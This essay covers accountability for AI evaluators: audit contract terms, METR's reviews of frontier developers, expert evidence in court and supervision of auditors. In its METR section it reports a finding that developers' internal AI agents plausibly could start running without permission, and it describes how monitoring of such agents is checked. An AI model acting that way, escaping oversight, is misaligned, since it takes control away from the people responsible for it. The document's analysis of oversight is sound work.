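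A small computing budget makes a model look less capable than it is. When the UK institute raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the end. Instead of a fixed amount of free credit, which is a weak clause, a strong clause provides enough for scores to level off or requires the report to call the result a lower bound, which OpenAI also recommends. If a report claims to have measured what a model can do but doesn't state the budget, the evaluator probably accepted a weak clause or didn't notice the problem.

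### Confidentiality, corrections and redactions

A confidentiality clause is weak if it covers everything. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, "Confidential Information" includes the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the contract. On a literal reading, an evaluator's findings about a model are OpenAI's confidential information, and the evaluator can't tell readers what it agreed to. One excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets. The letter's signatories want narrower agreements and want evaluators to be open about the terms.

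A strong confidentiality clause lists what is secret and for how long, and does not include the findings or the contract itself. It should also protect the evaluator's secrets, because a developer that keeps the test questions could train its next model on them. OpenAI has offered some evaluators "zero-data retention", which means it does not store what they type.

A report that never mentions the terms was probably written under a broad secrecy clause. Asking the evaluator's staff may not help. METR tells its staff to base any comment about a developer on public information and to avoid sweeping statements outside official communications. This is a sensible way to prevent leaks, but it also means that readers can't infer much from the staff's silence about a company.

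Developers should get a chance to correct factual errors. But if the review has no limits, a company can argue about tone, emphasis and conclusions until the evaluator gives way. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeated rounds of feedback between reviewers and developers. This will catch mistakes, but readers can't see what else changed. Brundage and colleagues prefer a structured opportunity to correct errors that doesn't give the company undue influence over the conclusions. The developer would send its corrections in writing, with evidence, by a deadline. The evaluator would decide which to accept and publish a list of the changes. If a report only thanks the company for "helpful feedback", readers can't tell whether the company corrected a date or got a finding removed.

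A weak redaction clause lets the developer cut any non-public information without leaving a trace. The AI Evaluator Forum letter would allow only temporary cuts, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The list is reasonable, but "intellectual property" and "security" could cover a great deal, and the letter names nobody to settle disputes. A strong clause therefore needs a referee chosen by both sides before the work starts. The report should also mark each cut and give the reason, and the evaluator should state whether the missing material affects its conclusions. Readers should worry about a report on confidential systems that shows no redactions and doesn't mention them.

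### Publication and withdrawal

OpenAI's published contract lets evaluators use their work in research, but they must first submit any publication for "review and approval in writing". OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit the grounds for refusal or set a deadline for an answer. METR, Apollo and Irregular have all published reports after this kind of review, but readers can't tell how many others, if any, OpenAI has blocked.

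Another problem is that the contract counts unreleased "versions and snapshots" as non-public models. Evaluators often test an early version that the developer may change before launch, so their results could stay confidential after the product is on sale. OpenAI published these excerpts in November 2025 and may use different terms now. A few months later, it joined a METR project in which it had no right to approve the public report.

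A strong publication clause sets a date after which the evaluator can publish its findings, whatever the developer thinks of them. It also lets the evaluator report directly to the company's board, as the letter's signatories want. The most common sign of a weak clause is that the only public account of an outside test is a paragraph in the developer's launch document.

Withdrawal clauses get less attention, but a company that can withdraw silently can keep findings from being published without needing a veto. Under a strong clause, both sides announce the evaluation when it begins. Either can still withdraw, but the evaluator can disclose when that happened and publish its findings so far. If a report names the companies that finished but not those that started, readers should assume that silent withdrawal was possible.

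### Payment and later changes

A payment clause can seem harmless and still give the developer leverage. If the last instalment is due "on acceptance of the report", payment depends on whether the developer likes the report. Fixed payment dates are better, and having a third party hold the money in advance is better still. OpenAI offers to compensate all its evaluators, sometimes with free use of its models, and some decline. The letter's signatories also want protection from retaliatory lawsuits and some assurance that evaluators will keep their funding after an unwelcome finding. A report that states only that the evaluator "received no payment for a favourable result" omits how much the evaluator was paid and when.

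Contracts often don't cover what happens after the report is published. A developer can change the model the next day and keep quoting the old result. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. This requires a contract that obliges the developer to tell the evaluator about changes. A report with no version number or expiry date can usually be treated as out of date within months.

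### How much rests on the developer's word

Even under good terms, an auditor has to take some things on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They considered this the best existing practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more non-public material, accepts fewer of the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, the auditor takes even less for granted, and at AAL-4 it can rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the result. They think neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

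Suppose a developer claims that it monitors everything its internal AI agents do. An AAL-1 auditor might test the monitoring program and accept the developer's word that it covers every agent. An AAL-2 auditor might also read the logs and question the people who respond to alarms, but would still have to assume that the developer hadn't kept some agents off the logs. An AAL-4 auditor could rule out that kind of concealment.

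A conclusion that depends on several of the company's statements can be much less certain than any one of them. If each statement is 95% likely to be true and errors in them are unrelated, the chance that all of them are true is about 86% for three statements and about 60% for ten. Auditors can help by marking every important fact in a report as something they tested, saw in the records or heard from the company.

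### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shows what an unpaid evaluator can achieve with fairly good terms. For the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could use, METR wrote the public report.

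METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without permission on a small scale, but not the means to make this very hard to stop. The finding was unwelcome to all four companies, but none of them had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft as notice a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions. This was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, which had required the company's approval.

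The term allowing silent exit was much weaker. It applied until after the private reports, so a company could apparently read what METR had found and then leave the project silently. Suppose one developer in five has a serious problem, half of those leave after reading their private report, and all the others stay. Only 11% of the companies in the public report would then have a serious problem, even if the report were entirely accurate.

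Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It disclosed that some interesting details supporting its main claims had been redacted without a note.

METR left out some unflattering claims and linked those cuts to its relationships with the companies. A careful writer might have made the same cuts whoever the claims were about, but given that link, METR may well have been quicker to cut criticism than praise. It had no fee to lose, but it wanted to repeat the exercise in late 2026, which would again require the companies' consent.

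METR filled in the AEF-1 checklist for this report. Bak-Coleman points out that one contributor had recently left OpenAI, which the checklist didn't show. A checklist on the terms of engagement would be more useful if it also covered how many participants could have left silently and how many redactions the report doesn't mention.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the evidence

METR was blunter in May 2026, when it reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had written in February. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

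Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions were poorly framed and not detailed enough, and METR's own research had found that people answering similar surveys are often badly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, which can matter in a small survey (with 20 people, one answer is worth five percentage points). The argument also didn't account for the possibility that a model could speed up AI research considerably, and so add to the danger, before it could do all of the research itself.

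METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests since the release of Opus 4.6 suggested that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields.

METR published two versions of its review. It assessed the report as Anthropic first sent it in the original, and took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make in the updated version. METR explained the differences in an appendix, recommended that readers use the original, and promised another update if the final changes affected its opinion. If it had published only the updated review, readers might have seen a sound argument without learning that Anthropic had first made a weaker one.

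So an evaluator that depends on a developer for access can still tell the public that the developer's reasoning is poor. It helped that the criticism did Anthropic little harm, since METR accepted the conclusion and customers were already using the model. The review also had a narrower task than the four-company report. METR was assessing a written argument and could point to each weak step, which left less room for judgments that a working relationship can influence.

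### Why developers want limits

Security is the best reason for limiting access. Evaluators sometimes need models without the usual safeguards, and someone could do a lot of damage with these. Careful evaluators can also make mistakes. Irregular meant to keep its hacking tests off the internet, but OpenAI reported that an error in the setup had let the models reach it. An evaluator that wants the same access as a senior employee should therefore accept the same security rules. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, lets only the researchers on that evaluation see its output, and trains new staff with mock questioning. These precautions are a lot of work for a small organisation, but they protect the developer without giving it any say over the findings.

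Some results are also too dangerous to publish. According to UK AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for as much transparency as possible but would withhold sensitive details about weapons, hacking and ways around a model's safeguards. Readers usually don't need the method if the report gives the success rate.

Trade secrets are harder to handle, because they may be what an auditor needs to see. The Frontier Model Forum warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test if doing so would reveal valuable techniques. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read such material at the developer's offices under a strict secrecy agreement. The board could then receive the full report, and the public could receive a redacted one.

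Developers are also right to worry about factual errors. Their staff may be the first to notice that a test question has no correct answer, or that the evaluator's software keeps dropping information the model needs. Publishing such a mistake would mislead readers and hurt the company. Allowing a week or two for corrections does the public very little harm.

A developer could also argue that stricter terms would mean fewer evaluations, since no company has to let METR in. The four companies may have given up approval of the public report only because they could leave. This is a decent reason to accept a weak exit clause in a voluntary pilot. It is less convincing for the six companies in the White House accord, which have promised to hire an auditor by 31 December and would have to explain why they hadn't.

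### Clauses for a developer hiring an auditor

A developer could put these clauses in its contract this month. The time limits are suggestions.

1. Scope: The auditor tests the attached safety claims, which are in the developer's own words. It chooses its methods and may follow up anything unexpected.
2. Access: The auditor can use the same models, records and staff as the developer's senior risk assessors, apart from customers' data. It lists in the report every request that the developer refused.
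3. Time: The auditor has at least 40 working days, starting when its access works, plus one for each day of lost access.
4. Computing: The developer supplies enough computing for scores to level off. If they are still rising at the end, the auditor reports them as lower bounds.
5. Confidentiality: An annex lists what is secret and for how long. It can't include the auditor's conclusions or this contract. The developer does not store the auditor's test questions or train on them.
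6. Corrections: The developer has ten working days to report factual errors, with evidence. The auditor decides which corrections to accept and publishes a list of changes.
7. Redactions: In the same ten days, the developer may ask to remove trade secrets, personal or customer data, and details that would help an attacker. The auditor marks every cut and gives the reason. A referee named in this contract settles disputes within five working days.
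8. Publication: The auditor sends the full report to the board committee and publishes the redacted version within 30 working days of the first draft. The developer has no right to approve either.
9. Withdrawal: Both sides announce the audit when they sign. Either may stop, but the auditor may then publish the date, the reason and its findings so far, subject to clause 7.
10. Payment: The developer deposits the whole fee with a third party, which pays the auditor on fixed dates whatever it finds. The developer may not sue the auditor or cut off its access over a finding made in good faith.
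11. Later changes: The auditor names the exact version it tested. The developer reports any major change within five working days and stops citing the audit for the changed system until the auditor has looked at it again.

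## Challenging an expert's opinion in court

An expert witness has to answer questions under oath from someone who wants to prove the opinion wrong, and in the United States a judge may first decide that the jury shouldn't hear the opinion. An AI evaluator can publish a report without facing such questions. Courts have also heard people vouch for their own company's software, with mixed results, mainly because a lawyer can't ask about a fault that only the vendor knows about.

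### What the judge checks

For much of the twentieth century, American courts generally admitted scientific evidence if scientists in the field accepted the method. In 1993, the Supreme Court changed the federal test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, which requires trial judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. The Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives a wrong answer, whether there are standards for using it, and whether the field generally accepts it.

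Some AI evaluations would do well on these Daubert factors. An evaluator who measured how many tumours an X-ray program misses could state an error rate and describe the test. An evaluator who read 200 transcripts and concluded that a model is unlikely to deceive its users would have more trouble, because nobody knows how often such conclusions are wrong.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to cover engineers and all other experts. A tyre had burst on a minivan, killing a passenger. The family's expert, Dennis Carlson, had a master's degree in mechanical engineering and had worked at Michelin for ten years. He looked for four signs that a driver had run the tyre with too little air or too much weight. If he found fewer than two, and no other cause, he blamed a defect. This tyre bore some of those signs, but Carlson considered them too slight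 to count. Nobody doubted his qualifications, but the trial judge excluded his opinion because Carlson couldn't show that his method worked on a tyre in that condition. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion.

Qualification is the easier part of the test. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness can qualify through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, so a self-taught hacker could qualify as an expert on breaking into a model. The side that calls the witness must then show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The last two requirements closely match PCAST's distinction between a method that works in general and one that worked on this sample.

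Rule 702 already contained nearly all of this before 2023, but many judges left the difficult requirements to the jury. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts those rules, explains that courts had treated the requirements as questions of weight, meaning how much a jury should believe the evidence, when they were conditions for admitting it. Since an amendment in December 2023, the rule has explicitly required the judge to find it more likely than not that the testimony meets every requirement.

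Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that an evaluator's method is reliable. Under the old practice, she might have let the jury decide, because a reasonable juror might disagree with her. Under the amended rule, she has to exclude the opinion unless she finds it more likely than not that the method is reliable.

### Why a paid expert can testify

Rule 702 does not require experts to be independent. A company's founder can testify for its product, as the founder of Cybergenetics did for TrueAllele, and payment by one side normally affects only how much weight an opinion gets. Judges have a practical reason to allow paid experts, since both sides pay theirs and a ban would leave hardly anybody to explain a medical scan or a computer log. A biased expert can also be right, and a reliable method gives the same answer regardless of who pays for the work.

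Lawyers can question experts about their fees. In federal civil cases, a hired expert must disclose the fee and list the cases in which they testified during the previous four years. Ethics rules in most states forbid paying a witness more if the client wins. But when each side's expert has charged $600 an hour, jurors have no obvious reason to discount one more than the other. Asking about fees also can't uncover a bias that the witness doesn't know about, like that of the psychologists who scored offenders differently depending on who they thought had hired them.

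The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, tried to deal with the problem in 1995, after the Supreme Court sent the Daubert case back to it. The court gave great weight to whether the experts' opinions had grown out of research they did independently of the lawsuit. A scientist who started a project before anyone sued had less reason to aim for a particular answer. If an expert had done the work for the case, the side calling that expert needed other objective evidence that the science was sound, such as peer review. None of the families' experts had published their work on the drug in a scientific journal, despite years of litigation, and the court kept their testimony out.

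This is a preference rather than a ban. The court also made an exception for fingerprint analysis, DNA analysis and similar fields, because their practitioners work mainly for the courts.

The Ninth Circuit's preference for research done independently of litigation would help only a little with AI. A developer that tested its chatbot two years before a lawsuit wasn't testing it for the lawsuit, but it still wanted to sell the chatbot. It is more useful to see what the developer's engineers wrote to each other when they had no reason to persuade an outsider, such as bug reports and records of failed tests. In the two cases below, the vendor's witness gave a much tidier account than a reader would have gotten from records like these.

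### The engineer who spoke for Horizon

Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office. When it showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster who ran it, and the Post Office itself prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters. According to the BBC, more than 900 were wrongly accused because of the faulty system.

Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence in support of Horizon in several of these prosecutions. In October 2010 he testified at the trial of Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey and whom the Post Office accused of stealing nearly £75,000. Misra's own computer expert, Charles McLachlan, did not have full access to Fujitsu's fault records, so he mostly had to suggest ways the system might have gone wrong. Jenkins could reply that he had seen no sign of such problems in her branch's data.

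The questioning brought out one real bug, which had affected a branch in Falkirk. Jenkins testified that Fujitsu had fixed it and that it did not explain Misra's losses. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

Less than a month before the trial, Jenkins had written a note about a different bug, which had affected about 60 branches. The jury never heard about it. Jenkins later explained that the bug occurred in a newer version of Horizon than the one that produced Misra's figures. That may be a good technical reason to think it hadn't caused her losses. But the jurors were deciding how far to trust Fujitsu's software and the people who checked it, and they could have weighed his explanation themselves.

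In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office on its prosecutions, learned that Jenkins had told outside investigators about two bugs that he had not mentioned in his recent witness statements. Clarke advised in writing that Jenkins had breached his duties as an expert by withholding what he knew, that his credibility was "fatally undermined", and that the Post Office should not use him as an expert again. He also warned that people already convicted might need to know.

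The Post Office looked for a new expert, but it did not give Clarke's advice to Misra. The advice became public only in late 2020, during the sub-postmasters' appeals. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others. Jenkins told the public inquiry in 2024 that nobody had properly explained an expert's duties to him. Clarke's advice was one lawyer's opinion, and a court would have to hear Jenkins's side before finding that he had misled anybody.

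The inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his report in July 2025, covering the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation. He also found that some Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could produce errors, while the organisation continued to maintain that its data was always accurate. He left the prosecutions and the expert evidence to later volumes. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, he wrote that volumes 2 to 5 had to appear together and that he was still some months from finishing. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest likely publication date.

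### Why the questions didn't work

Misra's lawyers asked sensible questions, but Jenkins knew far more about Horizon than anyone else in the courtroom. A lawyer can find a gap in an expert's reasoning by listening to his testimony, but she can't expose an omission unless she knows what he left out. The documents that would have shown what Jenkins left out belonged to Fujitsu, so the defence had to rely mainly on Jenkins himself and on the Post Office, which was prosecuting Misra.

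Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use a computer's records in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer was operating properly. Parliament repealed that requirement because it had become a nuisance for ordinary records, and judges went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. That presumption is reasonable for something as simple as a cash machine's clock. In the Horizon cases, however, it meant that a sub-postmaster had to produce evidence of a fault before the Post Office had to prove anything about the software, and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

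In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption for criminal cases. The call for evidence closed that April and did not itself change the law. Bringing back the old requirement would not have saved Misra, because Fujitsu could have supplied a witness to certify that Horizon was working, and the obvious person to ask was Jenkins. A better rule would make the prosecution disclose the system's known faults before relying on the presumption.

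### Cybercheck's founder on the stand

Cybercheck is software from the Canadian company Global Intelligence. The company told police that Cybercheck could search publicly available data and work out where a suspect's devices had been, sometimes in cases with no useful camera footage or phone records. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, was the software's developer and analyst, and he also testified about it as an expert witness in American trials, some of which ended in convictions.

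In Akron, Ohio, the defence lawyer Donald Malarcik looked into Mosher's background as well as his software. Mosher had sworn that he had previously served as an expert witness in Canada. Malarcik alleged in a 2024 court filing that this was false, which could easily be checked against court records. Prosecutors in several cases decided not to use Cybercheck's reports after defence lawyers began asking such questions.

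Defence lawyers also found two Cybercheck reports in one Akron murder case that gave essentially the same result for different dates. The date in the earlier report was more than two weeks after the shooting. This could have been a typing error, or the result might never have depended on the date. An outsider could not easily tell which, because the company did not keep the data needed to repeat the search.

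Both discoveries came from comparing what Mosher or his company had said with a document from another source. Earlier defence lawyers had the same right to cross-examine him, but they apparently lacked the time, money or suspicion to check his claims. A court-appointed defender with a dozen other cases can easily accept a confident witness's account of his own career.

The questioning never established how often Cybercheck was right. Whether a witness is honest about his record doesn't show whether his software works. A fairly simple test could have measured the error rate. A judge could have had somebody collect 100 phones whose owners agreed to reveal where they had been, mix in some false locations, and ask the company to say which were true. If the company made no errors in 100 independent cases, the true error rate would probably be below about 3%. Courts could have run this test without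 waiting for a long argument about source code.

### Experts the court appoints

Misra's jury heard from the vendor's expert and an expert for the defence. Jurors often can't tell which of two opposing experts is right, and may side with the one who explains things better. Rule 706 lets American federal judges appoint a neutral expert, whether or not the parties agree on the choice. The expert must report any findings to both sides, and either side can call the expert as a witness and cross-examine them. In most civil cases the judge decides how the parties split the fee, so, as in Gujarat, they can end up paying for an expert they didn't choose.

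Few judges use the rule. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal trial judges in the early 1990s and found that only about one in five had ever appointed an expert under it, many of them just once. Most thought the idea could be useful, but they said that suitable cases were rare, that they respected the parties' right to present their own evidence, and that they had trouble finding somebody neutral and arranging payment. They also tended not to realize they needed help until shortly before trial, when it was too late to get it.

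Finding somebody neutral would be even harder in an AI case, because so many of the people who understand frontier models have ties to developers, and appointment by a judge doesn't remove those ties. In the litigation over silicone breast implants in the 1990s, a federal judge appointed a panel of four scientists. One of them turned out to have taken money from a defendant while serving, and the judge kept him on the panel.

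Neutral experts can also disagree, as the two in Daniel Gissantaner's case did about STRmix. Their disagreement was still useful because it concerned only the sample from the gun, so the judge could concentrate on that. With only one appointed expert, the judge might not have seen how uncertain the answer was. Jurors who know that the judge chose a witness may well assume that witness is right.

In software cases, a court-appointed expert is most useful when they have the power to inspect. An expert who could read Fujitsu's fault records on the court's behalf before Misra's trial would probably have helped her more than one who gave a third opinion on the same incomplete data.

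### Putting the experts in the same room

Australian courts developed another method of testing expert evidence, called concurrent evidence or "hot-tubbing". The experts meet before the trial without the lawyers and write down what they agree on, what they dispute and why. At the trial they give evidence together. The judge goes through the disputed points one by one, and the experts can question each other. English civil courts have had formal rules for it since 2013.

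An expert can often spot a weak answer that a lawyer would miss. If one expert says that a model can't do a task because it failed 50 times, the other can ask how much computing time the model had. The written statement also stops experts from arguing about points they privately agree on. But a confident speaker can dominate the session, and an expert who has spent a career testifying may be more persuasive than a better scientist who hasn't.

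A challenge can achieve more when both experts have the documents, as they did in the sub-postmasters' civil case against the Post Office. For the 2019 trial over Horizon's reliability, each side hired an independent expert, and the two wrote a series of joint statements. By then, the sub-postmasters had forced disclosure of Fujitsu's log of known errors and thousands of its support records. The experts still disagreed about how many bugs there were and how much they mattered, but they agreed that some had affected branch accounts. The judge found that Horizon's original version had not been remotely robust. Misra's jury had heard a similar argument in 2010, but with much less of the evidence.

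### Hiding the client from the expert

Christopher Robertson, a law professor, has proposed a way to make hired experts more neutral without waiting for a judge. A party pays an intermediary for an expert opinion. The intermediary chooses a qualified expert and sends the case file without revealing which side asked, so the expert can't lean towards the client, consciously or not. If the opinion is favourable, the party calls the expert as a witness and tells the jury how it got the opinion.

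Litigants would need a reason to give up choosing their own expert, and Robertson and David Yokum looked for one in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (2012). They showed 275 mock jurors an online video of a staged medical malpractice trial with an expert on each side. Some jurors saw two unblinded experts, and the others saw one blinded and one unblinded. When neither expert was blinded, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. Calling a blinded expert roughly doubled a side's odds of a favorable verdict and moved average damages by more than $100,000.

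If a patient has a 46% chance of winning, the odds are 0.46 to 0.54, or about 0.85 to 1. Having the blinded expert would double the patient's odds to 1.7 to 1, a 63% chance. If the doctor had the blinded expert instead, the patient's odds would halve to 0.43 to 1, a chance of about 30%. A change of that size would be very valuable to a lawyer with a strong case.

The experiment measured whether blinded experts are persuasive, not whether they are right. A blinded expert would probably also be more persuasive than a hired one if both made the same mistake. The jurors in the experiment watched one short case alone at a computer, while real jurors sit through days of evidence and then argue about it.

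A party could also abuse the method by asking again until it got the answer it wanted. Suppose only one qualified expert in five would support the party's claim. If the party asks five experts, the chance that at least one will support it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Each expert would be blinded and sincere, but the jury would hear only the favourable opinion. The intermediary should tell the court how many opinions the party requested.

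Blinding evaluators is a bit more practical in court than in a safety audit. An evaluator who tests a well-known chatbot will recognise it, but needn't know whether the developer or the person suing it requested the test. Sometimes the evaluator could work this out from the file, for example if it contained internal test results that only the developer could have supplied. It would also be hard to find evaluators with no prior feelings about a famous developer.

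### When nobody can answer for the software

Jenkins and Mosher had to testify, but an American court may admit the output of an AI program with no expert at all. A police officer might type a question, print the answer and read it to the jury without knowing how the program works or how often it is wrong. Furman notes that Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply then, because no expert is testifying. A party can also offer the output with a written certificate under Rule 902(13), which shows only that the output came from the program.

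The other side can object that the output is unreliable, and can offer its own expert, published tests or examples of the program contradicting itself. But it can't expect a useful answer from the officer about training data or error rates, and a program can't take an oath. In practice, the person whom the evidence hurts has to pay to investigate somebody else's software, which is roughly what happened to the sub-postmasters.

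People who work in the courts disagree about how often AI evidence is offered without an expert. The Department of Justice (DOJ) told the evidence committee in May 2026 that the problem had not yet arisen. In testimony for a January hearing, one witness reported finding no case in which anyone had offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). Federal public defenders, however, told the committee they were already seeing AI evidence without experts.

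These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the witness searched for generative AI in published decisions, while the defenders were describing their own cases and a wider range of programs. Most criminal cases end in a guilty plea, so evidence can put pressure on a defendant without a judge writing about it. Nicole Owens, a federal defender in Idaho, gave the committee the example of tools that extract data from phones. A plain copy of a phone's contents may not need an expert to explain it. But if the police use an AI tool to infer from the copy who is close to whom, the tool is doing work that an analyst would otherwise do.

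### Proposed Rule 707

The committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 to close this gap. The rule covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert. Such evidence would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements if Rule 702 would have applied to the same opinion from a person. The rule exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

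By the deadline in February 2026, the committee had received 59 written comments. Only three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Many people thought that "machine-generated" covered far too much, since machines also generate emails and faxes, and that nobody could say which instruments were simple. Others thought it was too early for a rule, or wanted standards separate from Rule 702. The committee's adviser rejected separate standards because an expert who relied on AI would then have to satisfy both sets.

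The most important objection here is that the rule might bring in more unreliable evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, liked the proposal's aims but warned that its text would probably have this effect. A party that now hires an expert might see the rule as official permission to save the money. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who advised the committee, answered that "the status quo already allows this". Roth is right about current law, but lawyers may be more willing to go without an expert once a rule describes how to do it.

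On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward, but it did not abandon the idea. Its members considered three redrafts, which differed mainly in their requirements for expert testimony. One would always require an expert to satisfy the judge that the AI was reliable. The strictest would also require that expert to testify before the jury. The members preferred the third, under which a party would ordinarily need an expert to satisfy the judge but could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation studies, "in exceptional circumstances".

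| | Published in August 2025 | Redraft preferred in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Machine-generated evidence | Products of artificial intelligence, with a definition taken from a 2020 law |
| Expert to satisfy the judge | Not required | Ordinarily required |
| Expert for the jury | Not required | Not required |
| Warning to the other side | None in the rule | Reasonable notice |
| Exempt | Simple scientific instruments | Facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof, such as distances on a map |

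The explanatory note to the redraft includes excellent questions for a judge, which would also serve a buyer of AI. Has anyone validated the system in circumstances similar to this case? What records does it keep and delete, and can somebody reproduce the result? Have organisations independent of the developer evaluated it, and can they and the opposing party get access to it? The question about records alone would have been a problem for Cybercheck. If nobody can explain how a system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude that answer, although a party could overcome this with expert testimony and studies showing a low error rate.

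The DOJ would prefer no rule. Its representative argued that judges can already demand experts when they need them, and worried that the rule would cover familiar technologies that contain some AI. Those are fair concerns about cost, but the department brings the prosecutions in which much of this evidence would appear, so it also has an interest in keeping the evidence easy to admit, while defenders have an interest in making it harder.

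Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has suggested a different solution in an article whose summary is reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). A witness generally can't repeat what another person said outside court to prove that it was true, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so an officer couldn't simply report that ChatGPT had named the culprit. The existing exceptions to the hearsay rule would let in the more trustworthy output. Judges would be working with familiar rules, and the proposal deals directly with the witness who knows nothing. The committee had doubted that hearsay law fits, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker in court, which is impossible with a program.

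### After the autumn meeting

The committee planned to present the redraft to technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn, along with a draft rule on deepfakes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake. Before the October symposium, LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged members to discuss whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

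Under the preferred redraft, an expert could persuade the judge that a program is reliable, perhaps in a written statement, and the jury could then see only the program's answer. The strictest redraft would fix this weakness, but a live witness doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, since Misra's jury heard from one. Access to the system's fault records and a chance to test it would probably help a defendant more than a few hours questioning the vendor's expert, and a good rule would require all three.

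The committee may not write a rule on AI evidence soon. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project because of the burden on lawyers, how quickly the technology changes and the difficulty of defining AI. Until a rule passes, a defendant facing an AI result that no expert has explained must ask the judge to apply Rule 702's standards anyway. The judge can agree, demand an expert, or let an officer read out the result.

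## Supervising the evaluators

A supervisor can stop a bad evaluator from moving on to its next client, because it sees the work of many evaluators and can put one out of business. Contracts and courts can't do this, since a good contract protects only one audit and a court looks at an evaluator's work only after a dispute has started.

A supervisor has to decide who may practise, inspect finished work, publish what it finds, investigate complaints, and suspend or expel evaluators. If it admits evaluators but never rechecks their work, it depends on what they choose to show it, which is how the crime laboratory in Washington kept its accreditation for so long. If it inspects but publishes nothing, buyers learn nothing from the inspections. If it has no power to expel evaluators, they can safely ignore it.

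### The accountants' supervisor

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has all of these powers. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to replace a system in which accounting firms reviewed each other, much as Elon Musk wants AI companies to do. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with it. PCAOB inspectors visit firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least every three years. They pick some audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. The board can fine firms and individual auditors or bar them from auditing listed companies.

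The PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, down from 46% the year before. The rate at the four largest firms was 20%. Inspectors tend to choose difficult audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. Still, these failures occurred among licensed professionals who have a century of agreed methods and know they may be inspected.

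The inspections also have weaknesses. The published reports don't name the clients whose audits were deficient, and the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. In the worst failure, between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former board staff who had joined KPMG and from others still at the board. KPMG staff then improved the paperwork for some of those audits. The scheme ended after somebody inside the firm reported it, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI supervisor's staff would face the same temptation in a much smaller field, where inspectors and evaluators would probably have worked together before.

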